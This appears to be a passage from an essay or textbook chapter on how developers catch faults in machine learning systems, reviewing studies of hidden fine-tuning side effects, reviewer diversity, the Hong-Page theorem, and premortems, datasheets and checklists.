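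People and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. Under the looser rule, the researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three models identified, but only 5 points above chance on those that none did. They also scored only 7 points above chance on the datasets that looked most like ordinary training data, compared with 22 on those that looked least like it. A developer who used one of these models as a second reader would catch more side effects than by reading alone, but the model would often fail on the cases the developer also found hard.

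### How far the result applies to real training

The study does not prove that all people share this limit. The team recruited its participants through research laboratories, so the participants may have shared a professional blind spot, and nobody has tested whether people with other backgrounds would do better. They also worked alone, so the study does not show how well a group would do. A developer with days to spend on a dataset might notice more than a participant who had to choose within three minutes.

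Real post-training datasets are far larger than the study's, and people write some of the data in them, whereas all of the study's data were synthetic. The researchers mostly tested one very small model, and they measured effects only in replies to a single message. Many effects were modest, and a language model judged whether they had occurred.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the small model again on 540 datasets from an extended collection covering 18 behaviours. Only 66% of the datasets again passed the collection's stricter test for their target behaviour. Of those that passed, 96% also caused at least one other behaviour on the list, and the average was four. Even a developer who correctly predicted one side effect would usually have had others to find.

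The participants' task was easier than a developer's in one important respect, though, because they knew the eight possible answers. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.8, without giving it the possible answers, to read examples from each dataset and propose four possible side effects. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the 6,575 datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. For the rest, its best guess resembled the target weakly at most.

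## Whether diverse teams catch more

The people who tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning each worked alone, and most were doctoral students in the same field. If reviewers miss faults because their backgrounds are similar, a team with more varied backgrounds should miss fewer. This argument has four premises:

1. People notice what their experience has taught them to notice.
2. Experience differs between groups of people.
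3. A mixed team therefore notices more than a uniform one.
4. Teams act on what they notice.

Joy Buolamwini found that a face-detection program could not detect her face, which is a clear example of the first premise. The professionals whom de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed gave similar accounts of their own teams. But people can report only the faults that someone noticed, so these accounts leave out any that everyone on a diverse team overlooked.

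The second premise is true of some experiences. Someone who relies on a screen reader, for example, knows where websites fail with one. But members of a group also differ from one another, and two engineers from different groups may have taken the same courses and learned to run the same checks. Diversity helps a team catch a fault only when its members' experience differs in a way relevant to that fault.

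The third premise can fail even when a team is diverse. The commission that examined Clever Hans included a circus manager and a psychologist, yet all thirteen men missed the questioners' small movements. Whether a diverse team notices more depends on how often its members overlook the same things.

### How much five reviewers miss

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each of five reviewers misses 60 of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular flaw is $0.6^5 = 0.078$, so the team misses about 8 flaws.

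Now suppose that 40 of the flaws are invisible to all five reviewers, and that each reviewer still misses 60 overall. The 40 flaws that each one finds must all be among the 60 visible ones, so each reviewer misses a third of those. The share that $n$ such reviewers jointly miss is

$$0.4+0.6\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{n}$$

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 40% of flaws are invisible to everyone |
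|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 40.0% |

Each reviewer is equally good in both columns, so testing them one at a time would not show which column describes the team.

Comparing their findings could even reassure them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by searching twice, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals found both times. Two reviewers with the shared blind spot would each find 40 flaws, with about 27 in common. The same method would estimate 60 flaws, leaving out the 40 that neither reviewer could see. By this estimate, five such reviewers would appear to have found almost all the flaws.

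A sixth reviewer with the same blind spot would leave 40% of the flaws undiscovered, even if they found every visible one. A reviewer who found only one flaw in ten, but was as likely to find hidden flaws as visible ones, would reduce that to about 36%. One who found 40% of each kind would reduce it to 24%. The strongest argument for diversity is that a reviewer who performs poorly alone may add more to a team than an excellent one who resembles the existing members.

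However, the new reviewer helps only if they can see flaws the others cannot. If half of the hidden flaws are undetectable by human readers, as the trait in the owl-loving model's lists of numbers seems to be, at least 20% will remain no matter who joins the team.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Engineers can also combine their models by averaging the predictions. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and their errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

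$$\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4}=\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. Averaging two models halves the variance if their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but doesn't reduce it if they always make the same errors ($\rho = 1$). With $n$ models the variance is $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/n\big)$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ however many models the engineers add.

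Variance measures only how much the errors scatter around their average. Suppose two models both predict women's test scores 6 points too low on average, and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. For women, the average squared error of either model alone is $6^2+10^2=136$. Averaging the two models' predictions lowers this to $36+90=126$ if the remaining errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to $36+70=106$ if the correlation is 0.4. The 36 stays the same because both models are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. A mixed team can therefore produce more accurate predictions that are just as biased against women.

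### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether engineers' backgrounds affect the bias in their models in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked about 400 engineers to all build models that predicted people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application. Each model then made predictions for 20,000 new people, about 8.2 million predictions in all. These people had taken an OECD standardised test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. They also gave the models pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

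The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups, three of which received unrepresentative training data. According to the study's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the people in that sample fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, which biased the data against women.

| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | This was the comparison group |
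| Representative data | Predictions were less biased, and engineers worked longer and responded more to incentives |
| Unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | Predictions were more accurate, mainly because they varied less and not because they were less biased |
| Unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting for a skewed sample | Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder |

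Most of the bias came from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each group, and the engineers with representative data responded more strongly, seemingly because an extra hour of work was worth more to them.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers who scored low on an implicit bias test wrote less biased code than other engineers. This counts against the simplest argument for diversity, that an engineer from an affected group will notice the bias and remove it.

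But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging two men's models repeated many of the same mistakes. Averaging a man's model with a woman's added equally predictive information with uncorrelated errors, which improved accuracy even though neither engineer was less biased. If both had learned the same bias from the data, averaging would have left it in place, like the 6 points in the example above.

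VentureBeat, a technology news site, misinterpreted the paper and had to correct its headline and article. The corrected article explained that individual engineers were about equally biased, but that men were more likely to make the same errors as one another.

### How much the experiment can settle

The sample limits what the experiment can show about minorities. The engineers were 71% male, 52% East Asian, 28% White and 15% Indian. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, which is about 20 people spread over four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The workshop paper also describes the effects without giving their sizes, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the experiment would have detected.

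Most participants were students in a university machine-learning course, and the task was graded homework. The students had worked for an average of 1.2 years, though 31% had already been software engineers at well-known companies. Another 60 participants were freelancers with an average of almost four years' experience. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had planned to recruit 200 professional developers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about experienced engineers than they had hoped.

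The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their models afterwards. This design tests whether different people's errors cancel out, but not whether a colleague would have pointed out that the sample looked wrong. The engineers could not choose a different label or question whether the company should build the tool. A decision of that kind caused the harm in the health program that predicted cost instead of illness.

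The result is still more informative than most studies of team diversity, because the researchers assigned the data at random and knew the correct answers. But they could not assign engineers a gender or an ethnicity, so some other difference between the groups may explain the correlated errors. Cowgill's (2026) list of selected publications, issued in May, still gives only the 2020 conference version, and there seems to be no published replication.

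### The theorem that diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Page later wrote that the claim "diversity trumps ability" was as true as 1 + 1 = 2, and advised companies hiring from thousands of smart applicants to look for difference instead of simply ranking them.

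In the theorem, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and the aim is to find the best one. A problem solver is a fixed rule that takes one solution and returns another. The theorem requires the following conditions:

- All solvers agree on the values, no two solutions have the same value, and one solution is the best.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and using the same solver twice in a row adds nothing.
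- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- A group works by taking turns until nobody can improve the solution.
- There are unlimited identical copies of each solver.

Under these conditions, for some $N_1$ and $N$ with $N \geq N_1$, $N_1$ solvers drawn at random together outperform the $N_1$ individually best solvers from a random pool of $N$.

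Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions. It has four solutions, and the table shows where each of three solvers goes from each solution.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

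Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 reaches a value of 0.75 and each of the others about 0.69. Fifty copies of solver 1 still average only 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. If solver 2 joins solver 1, solver 2 moves the group from b to c and solver 1 then moves it to d, so the pair always finds the best solution.

Solver 3 also differs from solver 1, but adding it to solver 1 doesn't help because it never makes progress where solver 1 is stuck. Yet solvers 2 and 3 together reach an average of 0.81, which beats any number of copies of the best solver. In this example, difference helps only when one member can continue where another has stopped. Romaniega similarly concludes that the theorem requires someone who can improve where others fall short, which depends on ability as much as diversity.

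### The criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Under those assumptions, the full set of solvers always succeeds and the best one sometimes fails, so a group containing everyone must beat a group of copies of the best.

Her illustration uses six solvers, each matched to a number on a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include every number, so fifty randomly chosen solvers will almost certainly include at least one copy of each. Ten thousand rolls will produce roughly 1,700 copies of the best solver, so the best fifty out of ten thousand will all be identical. A company would not face this choice, because its applicants are not copies of one another, and fifty employees chosen for their ability would not all approach a problem the same way.

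The theorem's most important condition for finding faults is that, for any solution except the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. For reviewers, this means that every flaw is visible to at least one of them. The theorem therefore assumes that the reviewers share no blind spot, but one of the things a developer needs to find out is whether they do.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not rely on the theorem. They placed random values at 2,000 points in a circle and gave each solver three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which it tried in order as it searched for higher values. This allowed for 6,840 possible solvers. Ten solvers chosen at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers.

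Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the positions where two solvers' lists of steps differed. In her run, the random group scored 131 on this measure and the best group 120, out of a possible 135. When she built groups with the maximum score, they all did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew well.

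This is good evidence against that measure of diversity, but weaker evidence against diversity itself. The measure treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable.

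Later work has mostly tried to find out when diversity helps. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that people who excel at the same task often search in similar ways and so get stuck in the same places. Members of random groups are more likely to search differently from one another when a problem has many misleading partial solutions and many ways to search. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show if or when.

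Experiments with people have also given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that the prediction held when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

### A model without clones

*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) uses a simpler model that avoids clones and lets ability and diversity vary separately. There are 20 possible skills, and a problem is harder when fewer of them are useful for solving it. Two people have two skills each, and each useful skill works with some probability. The table gives the team's chance of success at the two extremes.

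| Team | Only one of the 20 skills is useful | All 20 skills are useful |
|---|---|---|
| Same two skills, each works 50% of the time | 7.5% | 93.8% |
| Different skills, each works 50% of the time | 10.0% | 93.8% |
| Same two skills, each works 70% of the time | 9.1% | 99.2% |
| Different skills, each works 40% of the time | 8.0% | 87.0% |

Ability matters more than variety when almost any skill will solve a problem, but when only one will, a team with different skills has an advantage even if its members are somewhat less able. Many unintended patterns resemble problems that require one particular skill. For example, portable X-ray scanners would have stood out to someone who knew how hospitals use them, but general skill in machine learning would have been little help.

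Geller and Misiurewicz also apply the model to defending an organisation, where the team must block every line of attack an attacker uses. If two defenders have the same ten skills, each of which works 70% of the time, they stop an attack along two random lines about 20% of the time. This rises to 49% if they have ten different skills each and so cover all 20. Checking a system before release is similar because one unchecked area can be enough to cause harm.

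### Which kind of diversity matters

People often switch between meanings of diversity without noticing. De Souza Santos and colleagues distinguish social diversity (such as age, gender and ethnicity), informational diversity (education, technical knowledge and professional experience), differences in values, and cognitive diversity (differences in how people reason and approach problems). Hong and Page's solvers have no gender or profession, so their theorem concerns only cognitive diversity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that ignoring such distinctions can lead to unjustified inferences.

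Using the theorem to justify a policy of hiring more women, for example, requires evidence that men and women approach the relevant problem differently. The correlated errors in Cowgill's experiment are some evidence of this for one prediction task, but they do not show the same for reading training data or testing a chatbot.

Different faults call for different knowledge. A darker-skinned tester could have found the face-detection fault just by using the program. Someone of any ethnicity who had studied access to health care might have questioned the use of cost as a measure of illness. A company that wants to catch more faults should therefore first work out whom a system will affect and how its data was recorded, then look for reviewers who know about both.

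Working in a group can help even without much diversity. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that 10% to 20% of people solve a well-known logic puzzle alone, compared with about 70% of groups. If each person has a 20% chance of solving it, a group of five has a 67% chance of including someone who can. Groups may therefore do better mostly because the other members recognise a correct answer once they hear it. A colleague's suspicion about a dataset is harder to confirm by discussion alone.

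### An experiment with student pairs

There is still little recent evidence about team composition. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 pairs of software engineering students were asked to help plan an AI system for approving loans at a fictional bank. Each pair gave 24 proposed features a priority from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high). Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would have flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

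The researchers compared 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with 14 pairs that did not.

| Average number of features per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both kinds of good decision, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

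The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more of the risky features but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, so the overall difference was small. The paper's title is much stronger than its evidence, because Magalhães and colleagues considered the sample too small for statistical tests and treated the numbers only as signs of a trend.

The researchers paired students at random, but they decided which kind of diversity to analyse only after collecting information on gender, race, disability and other characteristics. They chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. This also weakens the comparison, because with several characteristics to choose from, some differences as large as the one they found would probably appear by chance.

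Even a clear result would have shown only how the students judged the features on a list, not whether they would have thought of a problem missing from it. The pairs' written explanations come a little closer to showing that. Pairs with an LGBTQ member referred more to inclusion, while the others more often weighed social concerns against profit, although both groups rejected features they considered discriminatory.

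### Why labellers' disagreements matter

Diversity among data labellers raises a further problem, because developers have to turn several opinions into one label. Suppose only 20% of potential labellers know a coded insult, and five randomly chosen people label each comment. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them recognises the insult. But if the developer keeps only the majority answer, at least three must recognise it, and the chance of that is 5.8%.

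Recruiting more labellers who know the insult helps, but two on a panel of five would still be outvoted. The developer could instead have someone check every comment that even one labeller flags, which would catch more insults but also produce more false alarms. If each labeller wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, and their mistakes are independent, the five together will flag about 23% of harmless comments. The benefit of a diverse panel therefore depends on whether the developer has the resources to review comments on which labellers disagree.

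### From noticing a fault to fixing it

The fourth premise, that teams act on what they notice, is often false. OpenAI measured the rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins months before it looked for the cause. Most of the engineers who received a warning and Cowgill's guide to correcting a skewed sample did not follow the advice.

Programmers' attitudes may affect how they respond to bias as much as their knowledge does. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly assigned 263 US programmers to read an account that gave programmers either high or low responsibility for AI's effects. Those who read the high-responsibility account expressed a stronger intention to correct bias. The account made the most difference to programmers who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups. Those who favoured equality had strong intentions whichever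 account they read.

The experiment measured what programmers said they would do, and people often do less than they intend. But if the effect carries over to real work, a manager could increase the chance of a correction by making someone clearly responsible for it, without changing who is on the team.

Diversity can also make it harder for a team to act. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite earlier research in which communication problems and conflict slowed some diverse teams' decisions. Magalhães and colleagues write that the benefits depend on people feeling safe to speak, and that hostile workplaces can cause anxiety and drive members of underrepresented groups to leave. If the only person who notices a fault keeps quiet, the rest of the team won't know about it.

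### Asking one person to speak for a group

A common objection to relying on diverse teams is that colleagues start to treat a minority member as the representative of a whole group. That person may have to review every question about race or disability on top of their ordinary work, and may get the blame for a fault they did not foresee. They may also not want to discuss their identity at work. Neither employers nor researchers can expect LGBTQ professionals to disclose their sexual orientation on request, which is why Magalhães and colleagues collected this information anonymously and only after the task.

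The objection to assigning the search for faults by identity is strong, and the practice is also ineffective. Suppose 30% of a group would notice a particular fault. One team member from that group has a 70% chance of missing it, and colleagues who take that person's silence as approval may stop looking. Cowgill's results give no reason to expect an individual woman or minority engineer to write less biased code than anyone else, so they don't justify assigning such work by identity.

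Employers can value fair hiring for its own sake without expecting particular employees to find particular faults. To learn how a product works for a group, a company can pay several outside testers from that group. If each tester has an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will notice it. The testers still need to use the product in the circumstances where it fails, and the company needs a way to examine a complaint that only one of them makes.

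## Deliberate questioning of assumptions

A team can also change how it looks for faults without changing its members. Several procedures make people question a plan they already believe in.

| Procedure | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | A plan and the people who know it | Assume that the plan has failed and write down why | Possible causes of failure, and changes to the plan |
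| Considering the opposite | A conclusion and the evidence for it | Ask how they would judge the same evidence if it had pointed the other way | A revised judgement or a rival explanation |
| Assigned critic, or devil's advocate | A proposal that the group favours | One member argues against it, whatever they really think | Objections that the group has to answer |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A list of the system's parts or steps | Write down how each could fail, and score the danger | A ranked list of failures |
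| Datasheet | A dataset and the people who collected it | Answer fixed questions about its origin, contents and uses | A document for anyone who uses the data |

Filling in a datasheet can lead a team to find out something that none of its members knew, whereas a premortem or an assigned critic draws mostly on what the team already knows.

### A premortem on a triage model

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, which he describes in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service guide,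 tells teams to deal with the two or three most serious items first and to reread the list every three or four months.

Suppose a hospital has built a model that ranks patients by urgency as they arrive at the emergency department. The inputs are age, pulse, temperature, time of arrival and the nurse's typed notes. The label records whether a past patient went to intensive care within a day. The model does very well on held-out visits. Before the launch, two engineers, a doctor, a nurse and a records manager hold a premortem. The leader asks them to imagine that a year has passed and the hospital has withdrawn the model because several patients collapsed in the waiting room.

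- The doctor writes that intensive care was often full, so some very ill patients stayed on ordinary wards and the data labelled them as less urgent.
- The nurse writes that notes are shorter when a patient speaks little English, and that the model may treat short notes as a sign of a mild illness.
- The records manager writes that staff sometimes add to the notes after a doctor has seen the patient, so the model learned from information it will not have on arrival.
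- An engineer writes that the hospital is about to open a second site with different patients.

These are useful suspicions, and the team can test them. To test the nurse's idea, for example, the engineers could shorten the notes of patients who turned out to be very ill and see whether the patients' scores fall.

Suppose also that the thermometers in the resuscitation room, where staff take the sickest patients, record whole degrees, while those at the front desk record tenths. Staff used the resuscitation-room thermometers for 80% of the patients who later went to intensive care, but for only 2% of the others. About one front-desk reading in ten is a whole number by chance. The share of whole-number readings is therefore $0.8+0.2\times0.1=0.82$ among intensive-care patients and $0.02+0.98\times0.1=0.118$ among the others, so a whole number multiplies the odds of intensive care by about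 seven. Any other reading cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were.

After the launch, nurses will take everyone's temperature at the front desk. Nine in ten of the sickest patients will then have a reading that lowers their score. Nobody raises this in the premortem because nobody has noticed the difference between the thermometers. The team would probably also miss a pattern spread over many inputs, such as wording, arrival time and past visits that together indicate a patient's income.

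### What the 30% figure measured

Advocates of premortems often cite a 30% gain from imagining that an event has already happened. Klein writes that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and attributes the figure to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

*The premortem*, Collins's online review of the evidence, explains that Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons people gave for an event. People who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not show that people identified reasons "correctly". A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 benefits only if one of the extra three is a real fault that it would otherwise have missed.

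Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students suggested improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not differ from a control group.

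Lower confidence helps only if people were too confident. People can also become less sure of a plan without finding any of its faults.

The best evidence that premortems help people find faults comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method a team had used scored its list. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, so the experts could also compare the lists with what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at identifying the serious risks that the original project had missed. However, there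 were only about 17 to 25 teams, and engineers can reason about a fuse from physics, which nobody can do for a pattern in hospital records.

Premortems may also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team may behave differently. But a developer who reasoned this way might blame the imagined failure on the hospital misusing the triage model, and overlook a badly chosen label.

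Klein's examples suggest that a premortem mainly gets people to say what they already know. In one, a team member who had said nothing throughout a long planning meeting pointed out that an algorithm would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023), a writer for the research organisation MITRE, recalls a class in which Klein asked for comments on the workshop's agenda. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

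### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be objective does not work well. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave students with strong views on capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Students told to be as unbiased as possible still found the study on their own side more convincing. The bias was largely corrected in other students, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

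Other general warnings have also had little effect. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment on legal negligence in which an explicit instruction to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. The reminder in Cowgill's experiment with engineers did little to reduce bias.

The procedure suits machine learning because a good test score gives developers little reason to look further. The triage team could ask what it would have investigated if the score had been poor. It might list the labels, the timing of the notes and how staff recorded each measurement, and it can check these even though the score was good. The team could also ask what would explain the score if the model had learned nothing about illness.

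Asking for too many counterarguments may be counterproductive. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure in a real exam. The effect on the students' judgements depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. A developer who struggles to think of a twelfth way for a model to fail may take the difficulty as a sign that the model is sound.

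### Assigned and sincere critics

A devil's advocate can object without seeming disloyal because the role requires it. But people seem to think harder about an objection when the critic means it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played the role. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions.

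A manager therefore does better to find someone who already doubts the model than to pick a critic at random. If everyone shares the same assumption, there is no such person to find. The manager may then have to assign a critic, who is unlikely to question the thermometers either.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers write down how each part or step of a design could fail, why, and what would happen. They usually score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which to deal with first.

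Suppose the triage team gives the nurse's concern about short notes a severity of 9 and a frequency of 4. If the engineers expect the held-out test to reveal the problem, they might score the difficulty of detection at 2, for a product of 72. But the held-out visits contain the same short notes, so the test would not reveal it. A more realistic detection score of 9 raises the product to 324. The result therefore depends on how well the team understands its own tests. Multiplying the scores can also mislead, since a rare fatal error scored 10, 2 and 5 gets the same product as a frequent nuisance scored 2, 10 and 5.

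The method makes the team consider every step, including the temperature reading, which they might never reach in a premortem. Someone might still write "broken thermometer" and move on, because a thermometer is a part that somebody chose and its usual faults are familiar, while the rule a model has learned about whole numbers is not on anyone's list of parts.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard form of documentation for datasets because machine learning had none. Its aims included reducing unwanted bias and helping people choose suitable data. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a dataset's creators answer questions in seven areas: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Answering them is partly meant to help the creators anticipate problems.

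In the triage example, asking how the data were collected could lead to the fault that the premortem missed. The records manager would see two kinds of thermometer if they visited the emergency department to find out how staff measured temperature, but would probably write "by thermometer" if they answered from memory.

In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked with it. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the rest. This is encouraging, but those engineers read a datasheet that someone else had completed, so the study does not show that writing one reveals faults its author had not noticed.

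Datasheets are written too late to affect some decisions. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) points out that teams produce such documents after building a dataset or model. It says that raising ethical questions beforehand is arguably more important, since a team can still decide not to build the system. At that stage, the hospital could choose a better label without discarding a finished model.

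### Whether checklists change what people do

A checklist can remind people of issues they might forget. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes one for this purpose but warns that people may mistake completing it for meeting the ethical requirements.

EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, published the completed checklists for the papers it accepted in 2025, giving researchers an unusually large sample. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them, each with 23 questions. When authors in the main track answered "no" to a question, 44.9% of their explanations were empty, very brief or otherwise inadequate. In 6% of the checklists, answers contradicted one another. The study also found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Some of them may have been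 right, but readers can't judge that when the explanation is blank.

Authors also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question. These forms cover finished research papers, so they are not evidence of how product teams use checklists during development.

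Evidence from companies is thinner but similar. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had written detailed templates for assessing harm. Data scientists largely ignored the templates, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed 225 AI start-ups and found that 58% had ethical principles. Many of those had never dropped training data, turned down a sale or made a similar sacrifice because of their principles. Only 6% of the companies approached replied, and those with principles may have been more willing to do so.

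### Structured impact assessments

In an impact assessment, a team lists a system's possible benefits and harms and proposes ways to reduce the harms. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested different ways of doing this in ten workshops with 54 people. Some groups started with a blank page. Others used structured methods, in which they either imagined that a product had become common and repeatedly asked what would happen next, or described what people affected by it would see, hear, think and feel. One of those people had to be someone the group found hard to relate to. The structured methods clearly produced better results than the blank page.

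Half of the workshops also had an AI tool that offered hints on request and could find related incidents. For a companion chatbot, groups with the tool produced 48% more ideas in total but only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). For a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, groups with the tool listed 46 risks and groups without it listed 42. Independent raters found the chatbot risks more plausible when they came from groups with the tool, but saw little difference for the kidney system. People's own ideas were more often about long-term effects on society, while the tool mostly suggested faults in the model's abilities.

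Only four workshops covered the kidney system, and the participants assessed products they had not built. Nobody could check which of their predictions were true.

### Surprising stories and past incidents

Nahar and colleagues tested a more realistic task, in which 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects. Most had shown little interest in such work. Everyone first worked unaided, then did a similar task with two short stories, written by a language model, about how their system might cause harm. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either plain stories or ones designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of the latter, maintenance software learns that a lift is rarely used and delays its repairs, which traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

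| | Time without stories | Time with stories | New categories of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Surprising stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

The surprising stories made people think longer and more widely. One participant had recorded no harms in the first task because he thought the subject irrelevant to his work on code generation. After reading the stories, he recognised that his system might do worse on code written by people who don't use English. The researchers counted categories of harm but did not test whether the systems had these faults. When they wrote to 25 participants two months later, nine replied. Six of the nine had read surprising stories, and they described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection. But people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

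Real incidents can also prompt developers to question their assumptions. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows developers news of AI failures related to the application they are designing. People could name an average of 2.42 more harms on their own after using the full tool than before, and 3.00 more after using a simpler version. The harms they named afterward were no more likely or severe on average than those they had named before.

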